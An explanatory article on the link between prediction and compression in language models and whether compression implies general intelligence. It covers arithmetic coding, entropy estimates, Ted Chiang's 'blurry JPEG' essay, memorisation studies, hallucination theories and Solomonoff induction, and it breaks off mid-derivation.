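# Whether compressing training data amounts to general intelligence or rules it out

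## How a predictor becomes a compressor, and what the question asks

Data compression means storing information in fewer bits than its original form uses. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and its competitors, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Information theorists have known since the middle of the twentieth century that a good predictor of text can serve as a good compressor of text, and vice versa. In recent years this equivalence has become part of the debate about artificial general intelligence (loosely, machine ability as broad as a person's), where writers who agree on the mathematics draw opposite conclusions from it.

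### Lossless and lossy

Lossless compression, used in ZIP archives and PNG images, lets a program rebuild the original exactly. Lossy compression makes a much smaller file, but the program can rebuild only an approximation. In a heavily compressed JPEG photograph, for example, edges smear and flat areas turn blocky.

Text can be compressed lossily, but it has no measure of loss like comparing the pixels of two pictures, because changing one word may leave a sentence's meaning intact or reverse it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) describes a scheme for chatbot replies that lets the wording change as long as the content and usefulness mostly survive, and in some cases it transmits a reply in fewer than 10 bits. Ten bits can distinguish only 1,024 messages, so nearly everything in such a reply has to come from what the receiver already has. The equivalence between prediction and compression,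 however, applies to lossless compression.

### Log loss and entropy

Lossless compression methods save space by giving short codes to likely symbols and long codes to rare ones. Log loss measures the ideal code length in bits. If a predictor gave probability p to whatever came next, its log loss at that step is −log₂ p. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4 and 10 bits for 1/1024. A predictor that gives one outcome a probability of 1 has zero loss if that outcome occurs and infinite loss if it doesn't, so practical predictors never give anything a probability of exactly zero.

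Entropy is the average log loss of a predictor that has the true probabilities. For a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the log loss is 0.15 bits for heads and 3.32 bits for tails, and the average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.47 bits per toss. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, proved in 1948 that no lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy.

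A predictor with the wrong probabilities does worse. One that treats the bent coin as fair uses a full bit per toss, 0.53 bits more than necessary. Statisticians call this excess the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Entropy of Ukrainian*, state that a language model's average log loss equals the entropy of the language plus this divergence. Better training can shrink only the divergence. Because the divergence is never negative, a model's average log loss on a representative sample of English is an upper bound on the entropy of English.

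### Arithmetic coding by hand

Log loss is only a score, but arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, uses the predictor's probabilities to produce an actual string of bits. It represents a whole message as an interval between 0 and 1. Each symbol in the message shrinks the interval to a fraction of its width equal to the probability the predictor gave that symbol.

Suppose the alphabet has three letters, E, H and T, and the message is THE. Before any letter arrives, a predictor assigns probabilities of 0.3 to E, 0.2 to H and 0.5 to T. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 in those proportions, in alphabetical order, so E gets 0 to 0.3, H gets 0.3 to 0.5 and T gets 0.5 to 1. The first letter is T, so the encoder keeps the interval from 0.5 to 1.

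After T, the predictor assigns a probability of 0.2 to E, 0.7 to H and 0.1 to T. The encoder divides the remaining stretch in those proportions, and H gets the part from 0.6 to 0.95. After TH, the predictor assigns 0.8 to E and 0.1 to each of the other letters, so E gets the part from 0.6 to 0.88.

| Letter | Probability | Stretch kept | Width | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
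| H | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.515 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.322 |
| Total | 0.28 | | | 1.837 |

The last step is to write the final stretch, 0.6 to 0.88, in bits. Each bit selects half of what remains of the line, so 1 stands for 0.5 to 1, 10 for 0.5 to 0.75, and 101 for 0.625 to 0.75. The interval for 101 lies inside the final stretch, so the code for THE is 101.

The decoder runs the same predictor. It finds 0.625 inside T's stretch and writes T, gives T to the predictor, divides the stretch again, finds 0.625 inside H's part, and so on. (It also needs to know the length of the message, or it would go on decoding forever.)

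The width of the final stretch, 0.28, is the product of the three probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the total log loss is 1.837 bits, and it takes about that many bits to specify a point in the stretch. Here it took three, because a code must use a whole number of bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that the code is always less than two bits longer than the total log loss, however long the message is. The paper also encodes the string AIXI with a different predictor. The log loss is about 5.7 bits and the code is 7 bits long, compared with the 32 bits that the four characters occupy in an ordinary file.

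A worse predictor means a longer code. If the predictor gives every letter a probability of 1/3 at each step, the final stretch for THE has a width of 1/27, the log loss is 4.75 bits, and the shortest code that fits is 11001, which has five bits.

Engineers pretrain a language model by teaching it to predict text. They run a large body of text through it, compute the log loss on every next token, and adjust the weights, the model's billions of internal numbers, to reduce the total. That total is the length of the arithmetic code. Delétang and colleagues conclude that current training protocols "use a maximum-compression objective". This holds even though engineers don't run an arithmetic coder in ordinary training.

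Converting a compressor into a predictor is just as simple. You append each candidate symbol separately to the text and measure how much the compressed file grows. A symbol that adds n bits gets a probability proportional to 2 to the power −n. Even gzip, a standard file compressor that doesn't model grammar, becomes a text predictor this way, though a poor one.

The word "lossless" applies to the model and the code together. Without the code, the weights still produce likely text, but that text may not match any passage they were trained on. Whether a language model counts as a lossless or a lossy compressor therefore depends on whether one means the model with the code or the weights alone.

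### How predictable English is

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used a guessing game to study how short the code for English can get. He asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and gave the right letter after each mistake. The person guessed 89 of the 129 letters and spaces correctly.

Shannon then copied out the passage, replacing each correctly guessed letter with a dash. An "identical twin" of the guesser, who would make the same guess at every point, could restore the original by filling in their own guess at each dash. The human guesser is thus the predictor in a lossless compressor.

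In a longer experiment, the subject guessed each letter until right, and Shannon recorded the number of tries. Most of the numbers were ones, so the list could be encoded in few bits. He used how often each number occurred to calculate upper and lower bounds on the entropy. With 100 letters of context, the bounds were 1.3 and 0.6 bits per letter, compared with 4.76 for 27 equally likely symbols (the alphabet and the space).

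Human measurements of this sort are imprecise. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019, *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment Using Mechanical Turk*) point out that Shannon relied on a single subject. They tested paid online workers and estimated the entropy of English at about 1.22 bits per character. Lavreniuk and colleagues repeated the game in Ukrainian with 184 volunteers and report an upper bound of 1.20, but they first discarded the weakest 65% of sessions, arguing that bored volunteers' guesses reveal little about the language. The figure is 1.83 when those sessions are included.

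A language model can take the person's place, and because it gives its full set of probabilities, no one has to infer them from a count of guesses. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran Meta's Llama-3.3-70B over 925 short stories from Reddit. The log loss was 2.56 nats per token, or 3.7 bits, since a nat is 1.44 bits. They assume three to four characters per token, which gives between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character. They call this consistent with about one bit per character, near the middle of Shannon's range. An ordinary text file uses eight bits per character.

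These figures depend on the text and on whether it was in the model's training data. In *LLMZip*, Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) measured 0.71 bits per character for an earlier Llama model on a Wikipedia sample that was probably in its training data, and 0.85 on a book that Project Gutenberg, an online library, had released only in May 2023.

No one knows where the code length stops falling as the context grows. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that it was within Shannon's bounds with 100 characters of preceding text and still falling at around 10,000. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, used roughly the first 131,000 tokens of each of several hundred books and scientific papers and saw no levelling off through twelve doublings of the context. When they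 shuffled blocks of the earlier text but left the nearest block in place, the context became less useful for predicting what followed, so the order of distant passages carries information as well as their vocabulary. Estimates of the entropy of English are therefore upper bounds that keep falling as predictors improve and contexts lengthen, and one old conjecture puts the limit at zero.

### What to count as size

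A compression figure also depends on whether it counts the size of the compressor. The raw compression rate does not. It is compressed size divided by original size, so one bit per character of an eight-bit file is a raw rate of 12.5%. Leaving out the compressor hardly matters for gzip, a program of a few kilobytes, but it matters a great deal for a language model, because the receiver needs the same weights to decode anything.

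The adjusted compression rate counts the model as part of the compressed file. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes. However well the model predicts, using it to compress one gigabyte of text produces a package more than fourteen times the size of the original, an adjusted rate above 1,400%. When it compresses ten terabytes, the same weights add only 0.14 percentage points to the rate. Delétang and colleagues estimate that large models need to compress terabytes of data before the adjusted rate becomes reasonable.

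Online coding, also called prequential coding, transmits data without sending the model's weights. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained model. The sender encodes the first piece of data with it, poorly, then trains on that piece and uses the improved model to encode the next. The receiver decodes the first piece and trains on it in the same way, so it has the same improved model when the second piece arrives. The total message length is the log loss accumulated along the way plus the length of the training program, which is short. The drawback is that both sides have to do all the training.

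These methods treat memorisation, the storage of particular passages in the weights, very differently. A model could reach a raw rate near zero on a novel by storing it. The adjusted rate would add back most of the saved bits, because it counts the weights that hold the stored text. In online coding, the sender encodes each chapter before training on it, so stored text helps only where the novel repeats itself. Another safeguard is to keep the raw rate but test on text newer than the model, as Valmeekam and colleagues did with their book.

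### Four claims and three meanings

*Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) mentions a "long-standing hypothesis that compression is analogous to intelligence". "Analogous" could mean several things, and people who argue about compression and intelligence often start from one claim and end up defending another.

The boldest claim is one of identity, that compression and intelligence are the same thing. Taken literally, it implies that gzip is slightly intelligent and that anything intelligent is so because it compresses. The weaker sufficiency claim is that a perfect compressor of rich enough data would have general intelligence or easily yield it. This leaves open whether there are other routes to general intelligence and whether anyone can build such a compressor. The evidence claim is that when one actual model compresses better than another, we have a reason to expect it to be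 more capable. This could be true over some range of models even if compression and intelligence were quite different things, just as height predicts weight.

The opposing claim, the exclusion claim, is that being a compressor rules out general intelligence. But Shannon's guesser, together with the imagined twin, was also a compressor, and nobody would call that person unintelligent for that reason. Anyone who makes the exclusion claim must therefore mean something narrower, for instance that a system that has only compressed other people's text lacks something a person has.

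Each claim also depends on what "general intelligence" means. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, with simpler environments counting for more. By that standard prediction is not enough, because the agent must also choose actions. François Chollet argued in 2019 for measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience so far. By this measure a huge training set counts against a model, because skill that took trillions of words to acquire is weak evidence of efficient learning. In everyday use, and in much of industry, the phrase means high scores on broad collections of tests, from school examinations to programming tasks. These tests are the easiest of the three measures to run but the most open to memorisation. A system that had stored every answer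 would pass them all, yet might show almost no intelligence by Chollet's measure.

The equivalence has two competing readings. On the imitation reading, which the writer Ted Chiang made famous by comparing ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG, a language model holds a degraded copy of its sources and can only reproduce versions of them. This reading leads towards the exclusion claim. The modelling reading, which comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and from Hutter, starts from the process that produced the data, such as the laws of motion behind a table of planetary orbits. A program that contains those laws can be far shorter than the table, so pursuing ever better compression should lead towards the laws. This reading supports the sufficiency claim and, in its strongest form, the identity claim.

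## Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG

The best-known statement of the imitation reading is *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, an essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. The New Yorker published it on 9 February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That day, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) praised Chiang's analogy as "brilliant" on his blog. People still cite the analogy in arguments about whether a language model is a copy of the books it was trained on.

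### The photocopier and the private server

Chiang begins with a photocopying error. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house whose three rooms were labelled 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three labels read 14.13. The company asked a computer scientist, David Kriesel, to find out why. A modern Xerox copier scans the page, stores the scan as a compressed file and prints from that file. To save space, the software finds similar patches of the image, stores one of them and prints it in place of the others. It had stored the three labels as a single patch, the one reading 14.13.

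In the passage that Althouse (2023) reproduces in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, Chiang says the problem was that the numbers came out readable but incorrect. A smudged label would have warned the reader, so he doesn't blame lossy compression itself.

He then asks you to imagine that you are about to lose the internet forever and want to keep a copy of all its text on a private server, which has only one per cent of the space you need. Lossless compression can't reach a hundred to one, so you write a lossy program that stores statistical regularities in the text. The program doesn't keep the exact words, so you can't search for a quotation. Instead, you add an interface that answers questions with the gist. Chiang thinks the result sounds a lot like ChatGPT. In the essay's central passage, which the blog post *Large Language Models Are Blurry JPEGs of the Web* quotes, he writes that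 "if you're looking for an exact sequence of bits, you won't find it". The blurriness is hard to notice because the approximation comes as grammatical prose.

Chiang uses the same comparison to explain hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that chatbots produce. A program that rebuilds text after discarding 99% of it will make up much of what it returns. He calls these inventions compression artefacts. They are as plausible as the room labels, and a reader can detect them only by checking the original.

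Chiang also compares chatbot writing to interpolation, which image software uses to estimate a missing pixel from its neighbours. In his example, ChatGPT is asked to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, and it generates text that lies between the two. He jokes that people have discovered a "blur" tool for paragraphs.

A heavily compressed JPEG looks bad, whereas the photocopier's output looked perfect despite its errors. Chiang took his title from the JPEG, but an invented date or citation is much more like the copier's incorrect 14.13.

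### What Chiang concedes about compression

Later in the essay, Chiang concedes much of the argument that good compression involves modelling the data. He describes the cash prize that Marcus Hutter offers for compressing Wikipedia, and Hutter's belief that the greatest compression requires understanding the text. As an illustration, Chiang imagines a file containing a million examples of arithmetic. Any compressor could shrink the file, but the best way would probably be to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program.

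A line such as "245 + 821 = 1066" takes up 17 bytes with its line break, so a million of them fill 17 megabytes. A calculator program of a few kilobytes can compute the answers, so they don't need to be stored. The questions do, because no rule generates them. Two random numbers below a thousand need about 20 bits, so a million questions take up about 2.5 megabytes. Chiang adds that the calculator would also handle sums that were never in the file. He extends the point to Wikipedia, where a program that contained the rule that force equals mass times acceleration could discard many of the words on the physics pages and rebuild them later.

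Chiang therefore accepts something close to the sufficiency claim, but he denies that the models of his day had got that far. His evidence also comes from arithmetic. GPT-3, the 2020 model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, almost always added or subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but with five-digit numbers it was right only about 10% of the time. Few web pages contain "245 + 821", so GPT-3 can't have been looking up its correct answers. Its wrong answers suggested that it didn't carry the one, although the Web is full of explanations of carrying. Chiang concludes that GPT-3 had a superficial approximation of arithmetic. Its successors add far more reliably, so this evidence is dated, but arithmetic is still a good test of whether a compressor has found the rule that produced its data.

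If GPT-3 couldn't do primary-school sums, why did its essays look so competent? Chiang's answer is that lossy compression of words looks smarter than lossless compression. A lossless ChatGPT, he says, would answer every question with a verbatim quotation, and people would think of it as a slightly better search engine. Because it rephrases, it resembles a student who puts ideas in her own words. This is a reason to distrust an impression, but it doesn't show that the impression is false. A student who paraphrases may or may not understand the material, and a teacher finds out by setting a new problem. The case against understanding therefore rests mainly on the sums. (Chiang also proposes judging a model by whether a company would train its next model on the text it writes.)

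Chiang argues that the particular compressors he discusses had stored correlations where better ones would have stored principles. He does not argue that a compressor can't be intelligent, although some people quote the essay as proof of this.

### Fortnow's frozen concentrate

A week later, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow replied on the blog Computational Complexity, in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023). He liked the essay but thought it described the wrong kind of compression. A JPEG decoder approximates one particular picture, but ChatGPT doesn't need to recover the existing Wikipedia article on a topic, because many other articles would explain the topic equally well. Fortnow suggested thinking of everything people have written as one random example of what they might have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice to make concentrate,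 and generation adds new randomness, as adding water turns the concentrate back into juice.

He makes this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A string can be described by a program that specifies a set of similar strings, plus a number that picks out the actual string from the set. If the set has m members, the number takes log₂ m bits. With a well-chosen set, the program and number together are about as long as the shortest program for the string.

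Suppose someone tosses a bent coin a thousand times and gets 900 heads. A very short program can specify the set of all thousand-toss sequences with 900 heads. The set has about 2⁴⁶⁴ members, so identifying the actual sequence takes another 464 bits. Without those bits, the program can still produce a sequence with the same proportion of heads, though almost certainly in a different order. In Fortnow's image, the short program is the concentrate and the 464 bits are the water.

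Fortnow admits that no algorithm can find the ideal program in general, and that a usable one also has to run quickly, so real systems will make mistakes. A commenter on his post defended Chiang, saying that the "original picture" in the analogy was the knowledge and grammar in the training text, which ChatGPT does try to reproduce, rather than the exact bytes. Domenic, in *chatgpt simulacrum*, called the analogy wrong and misleading, but observed that analogies are themselves a kind of lossy compression.

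In arithmetic coding, a decoder uses a language model to rebuild a passage exactly from its code. If you feed the same decoder random bits instead, it produces each possible text with the probability that the model gives it, which is how a chatbot samples a reply in the simplest case. Chiang's hypothetical lossless ChatGPT, which answers everything with quotations, would have to store the code for the whole Web as well as the model.

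Fortnow's image fits wording better than it fits facts. Choosing at random between "began" and "started" does an article no harm. But the year of an obscure battle is also effectively random for a compressor, because nothing else in the text implies it, and a randomly chosen year makes the article false.

### How much smaller a model is than its text

Chiang chose a hundred to one as an illustration. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the smallest model in Meta's Llama 3 family, which has 8 billion parameters (weights) and which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token, the text takes up 60 terabytes. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 16 gigabytes, so the text is about 3,750 times larger than the model.

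| What is stored | Size | Ratio to 60 TB of text |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang's private server | 600 GB | 100 to 1 |
| Weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama | 140 GB | about 430 to 1 |
| Weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama | 16 GB | 3,750 to 1 |
| Lossless code at 3.7 bits per token | about 7 TB | about 9 to 1 |

The last row uses the log loss that Zhong and colleagues measured for a Llama model on short stories. The code alone would be more than 400 times the size of the small model's weights, and a chatbot runs without any of it. (Morris and colleagues give the size of the text itself as about 7 terabytes, but that is less than half a byte per token, too little for uncompressed text.)

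On average, then, a small model discards far more than Chiang supposed, which isn't necessarily a defect. The Princeton blog post *I am, myself, a lossy compression* starts from the same mismatch between tens of terabytes of training data and a model of only gigabytes. It attributes to lossy compression both a model's approximate recall of its sources and its ability to answer questions it has never seen.

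### From storing to generalising

Morris and colleagues tested how loss and generalisation are related. They measure how much of a passage a model has memorised by how much the model shortens the passage's compressed code. But a good model also shortens the code for text it has never seen, so they first removed any possibility of generalising. They trained small models, built like OpenAI's GPT-2, on strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704. Because no string helps to predict another, any shortening of the training strings' code must come from memorisation.

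As the researchers added strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so a model uses little of the extra precision for storage.

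The exact figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same method on different small models and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. Both figures are what training achieved, not proven maximums.

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with web text from which they had removed duplicates. To separate storage from generalisation, they compared each model with a reference model that had seen much more data. Models with small training sets memorised passages. As the amount of text approached a model's capacity, its predictions on new text got worse. Once the text exceeded that capacity, its predictions improved rapidly and it memorised less. With the largest training sets, a model could complete passages from its training data no more often than passages it had never seen. The researchers suggest that a model without room for each passage has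 to share information between passages, which leads to generalisation.

These results complicate Chiang's claim that a chatbot's paraphrases create an illusion of understanding. In the experiments, models began to generalise when they ran out of room for exact words, so a model that has lost the exact words may have learned something more general in their place. Generalisation here means only better prediction of new text, which falls well short of understanding a subject.

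If 3.6 bits per parameter also held for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which is far larger than the models in the random-string experiment, its capacity would be 28.8 billion bits, or less than 0.002 bits per training token. It could store at most a tiny fraction of its training text, but that fraction could still include many whole books. dkg's *AI as a Compression Problem* gives the size of *Moby Dick* as 1.2 megabytes uncompressed. At one bit per character, 28.8 billion bits would hold about 23,000 books of that length, if the weights held nothing else.

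### Whole books in the weights

Some models do store whole books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000, to test 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%.

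A probability of 0.1% corresponds to a code of 10 bits. At 3.7 bits per token, 50 tokens of ordinary prose would take about 185 bits, so the threshold is strict. As a check, the researchers ran Llama models on books published in 2025, after Meta finished collecting the training data. In one novel, the most predictable of about 62,000 passages still needed about 50 bits, excluding the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

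Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B. About 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* lay in passages that it would continue word for word with a probability of at least 1%. For 43% of the book the probability was at least 50%, so 50 tokens could be encoded in one bit or less. Less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta, was extractable at the reported thresholds.

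Such cases don't show up in averages. The same Llama model had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but virtually all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it regenerated the whole 304-page book with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Commercial chatbots can reproduce books too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of *Harry Potter* in long, nearly verbatim stretches, compared with 76.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its figure doesn't show how much of the book its weights contain.

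The researchers tried to extract the text of eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced two of the eleven almost completely. The settings differed between systems, so the percentages don't rank the companies.

Chiang's statement that you won't find an exact sequence is therefore wrong as a general rule, though it holds for most of the text a model has seen. JPEG compression applies the same quality setting to the whole picture, whereas a language model keeps a few works nearly intact and only faint traces of the rest. Cooper and colleagues found that models from different companies had often memorised the same passages, typically famous quotations that many websites repeat. Training to minimise total log loss would favour memorising such passages, because storing one that appears a thousand times saves bits a thousand times. The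 researchers say it is still not fully understood why models memorise some works and not others.

Memorisation has also brought Chiang's analogy into copyright law. In *The Fallacy of Compression*, Sag quotes a 2025 hearing in a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic, at which the plaintiffs' expert was reported as saying that the model compresses the expressive content of its training data. Sag calls the compression argument "technically accurate but thoroughly misleading". Mark Lemley, one of the researchers on the first book study, has represented Meta and Stability AI. In The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), he says he isn't sure whether a model "contains" a copy of a book or holds instructions for making one on request.

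Code length can't settle the legal question, but it can help distinguish passages whose information is mostly in the weights from those whose information isn't. If a passage takes one bit to encode given the weights, nearly all of its information is in them, whereas if it takes 185 bits, most of the information would have to come from somewhere else.

### Whether false statements are compression artefacts

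Chiang's other claim, that hallucinations are compression artefacts, has since become a formal proposal. *Do You Remember?* (2026) describes hallucination as "a fundamental property of any system that compresses and decompresses information". On this account, hallucination increases with the amount of information lost and the number of outputs that fit what remains.

Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech give a different explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

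They trace such errors back to pretraining. A base model, one with only this training, assigns a probability to every possible statement, so you can use it to sort true statements from false ones by accepting those above a certain probability. The researchers considered how this sorter would do, in theory, on a mixture of half valid statements and half errors. They proved that the model's error rate when generating statements is at least twice the sorter's error rate, minus two corrections. One correction is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which for a birthday is about 2/364 (the right date and "I don't know" both count as valid). The other measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies, and pretraining tends to make it small. If nothing in the training data indicates a person's birthday, the sorter can do no better than chance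 and gets about half the cases wrong. Doubling that gives an error rate close to one, so the model will be wrong almost every time it names a date.

Base models hallucinate even when the training text contains no errors. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the theorem predicts that a base model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The prediction relies on Alan Turing's method, which uses the share of items that occur only once in a sample to estimate how likely the next item is to be missing from that sample. The bound is therefore about birthdays that never appeared in the training data, so compression can't have lost them.

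A base model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid such errors, but it would be a poor predictor of text. Post-training, the later stage in which engineers turn a base model into an assistant, could teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests discourage this. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score than abstaining. They recommend stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. In their view, hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

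A JPEG decoder has to assign a colour to every pixel, but a chatbot can decline to answer. Detail lost in compression can therefore explain why a chatbot doesn't have someone's correct birthday, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer.

Some model errors do not come from lost detail. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, while DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning step by step, correctly counted one. Models also accurately reproduce falsehoods from their training data. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) attributes hallucinations to limited capacity, but it also lists several other causes that researchers have found, including outdated training data and well-known facts that crowd out obscure ones.

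*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) gives a more precise version of Chiang's explanation. In its setup, the training data contains every true fact and anything else counts as false, so unseen facts can't cause hallucinations. The model's only limitation is memory. Given a statement, it must output a confidence that the statement is one of the stored facts, when plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

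Guo and Li prove a lower bound on the memory a system needs for each fact. In the simplest case, the system accepts every true fact and mistakenly accepts a fraction ε of the false statements, which requires at least log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. An error rate of 1% requires at least 6.6 bits per fact, and 0.1% requires about 10. Each further tenfold reduction adds another 3.3 bits per fact, though it removes fewer errors than the one before.

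They also work out the best strategy when memory is fixed and log loss is the score. The system should be highly confident of every true fact, and it should give each false statement either zero confidence or the same confidence it gives a fact. With too little memory, the best system remembers everything it was taught but also confidently accepts some falsehoods. Guo and Li found the same tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger models they fine-tuned on invented ID numbers and real book ISBNs.

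Like the copier, such a system makes errors that look exactly like correct output. The theory is idealised and covers only facts that can't be inferred from anything else, but it fits the observation that letting a model look things up reduces hallucinations, because the facts no longer have to fit in its weights.

### Chiang's later essays

Chiang later turned to other questions in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, published in The New Yorker in August 2024. He used Chollet's distinction between skill and the efficiency with which a system gains new skills, but he mainly argued that art comes from making choices and that using language requires an intention to communicate.

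In June 2026 Chiang wrote in The Atlantic that AI is not conscious. *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word* (Toohey, 2026) summarises his central example. If a model writes a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, nobody thinks it has brought two conscious people into being. If the characters are instead "a helpful AI chatbot and a user", and a person types the user's lines, the chatbot is still a fictional character.

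According to *Тед Чанг*, on the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, Chiang also describes language models as statistical systems that predict the next word and can only reproduce patterns of moral reasoning found in their training data. He thinks real consciousness would need a body, senses and experience of its own. In *Science fiction-forfatteren Ted Chiang har allerede avvist den romantiserte forestillingen*, an interview with the games site Gamereactor, he says that generative AI isn't a thinking machine and is basically a tool of corporate power.

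Chiang consistently describes models as imitating their sources, but his argument no longer depends on compression. His doubts in 2023 depended on whether GPT-3 had worked out the rules of arithmetic, whereas his 2026 argument against models being conscious would be the same whether or not a model had done so.

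## Solomonoff's ideal predictor and what it proves

Chiang's imagined calculator compresses one kind of file because it contains the rule behind those files. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that draws on every such program for every possible file. Nobody can build this predictor, but theorems about it are the strongest support for the modelling reading.

### The shortest program for the digits of pi

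The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Fortnow used this measure, which makes precise the idea that a calculator is shorter than a long list of sums. Hutter's example, in the Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, is a string of 1,000 digits that begins 14159 and ends 01989. If the string looks random to you, you need about 3.3 bits for each digit, or 3,322 bits in all, and you can only guess the next digit. If you recognise the digits of π after the decimal point, you can send a shorter program that computes them, and you can use it to compute the 1,001st digit too.

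Suppose the program is 200 characters long, or 1,600 bits. That is about half the length of the plain code for a thousand digits. For a million digits, the plain code grows to 3.3 million bits, while the program grows only by the few bits needed to specify a million digits instead of a thousand. The digits of π therefore have very low complexity, even though gzip compresses them no better than random digits.

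Most strings have no such program, because there are fewer short programs than long strings. A long run of coin tosses, for example, usually has no description shorter than itself. At most one string in 1,024 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string.

### Averaging over every program

If you have seen only the start of a string, you don't know which program produced it. Solomonoff's solution, published in 1964, combines Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts with Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. His predictor keeps every program whose output begins with the data so far. It gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin n times, so each extra bit halves the weight.

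In the notation of Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, the predictor gives a string x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. To find the probability that the next bit is a 1, you divide M of the string with a 1 added by M(x).

These programs contain no randomness, but the predictor can still handle random data because a program may consist of a short decompressor followed by a compressed file. Hutter shows that M equals, up to a constant factor, a weighted average over all random processes whose probabilities a program can compute or approach from below. Each process μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ.

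A small example shows how the averaging works. Suppose a string of bits has only three possible explanations: a fair coin, with weight 1/2; "always 1", with weight 1/4; and "alternate, starting with 1", with weight 1/4. The data are a run of 1s.

| Bits seen so far | Probability given to another 1 | Log loss (bits) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
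| 11 | 5/6 | 0.26 | 1.68 |
| 111 | 9/10 | 0.15 | 1.83 |
| 1111 | 17/18 | 0.08 | 1.91 |

The second 1 rules out the alternating explanation, and each later 1 halves the coin's remaining share. The total log loss approaches 2 bits but never exceeds it, because "always 1" contributes its full weight of 1/4 to the probability of any run of 1s, and a probability of 1/4 corresponds to exactly 2 bits.

### The bound

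The proof for the full predictor uses the same reasoning. Call the generating process μ, and let μ(x) be the probability that it produces the string x. The mixture is a sum with one term for each process, and the term for μ is 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x). No term is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as this one term. Leaving aside the constant factor, this gives the dominance inequality:

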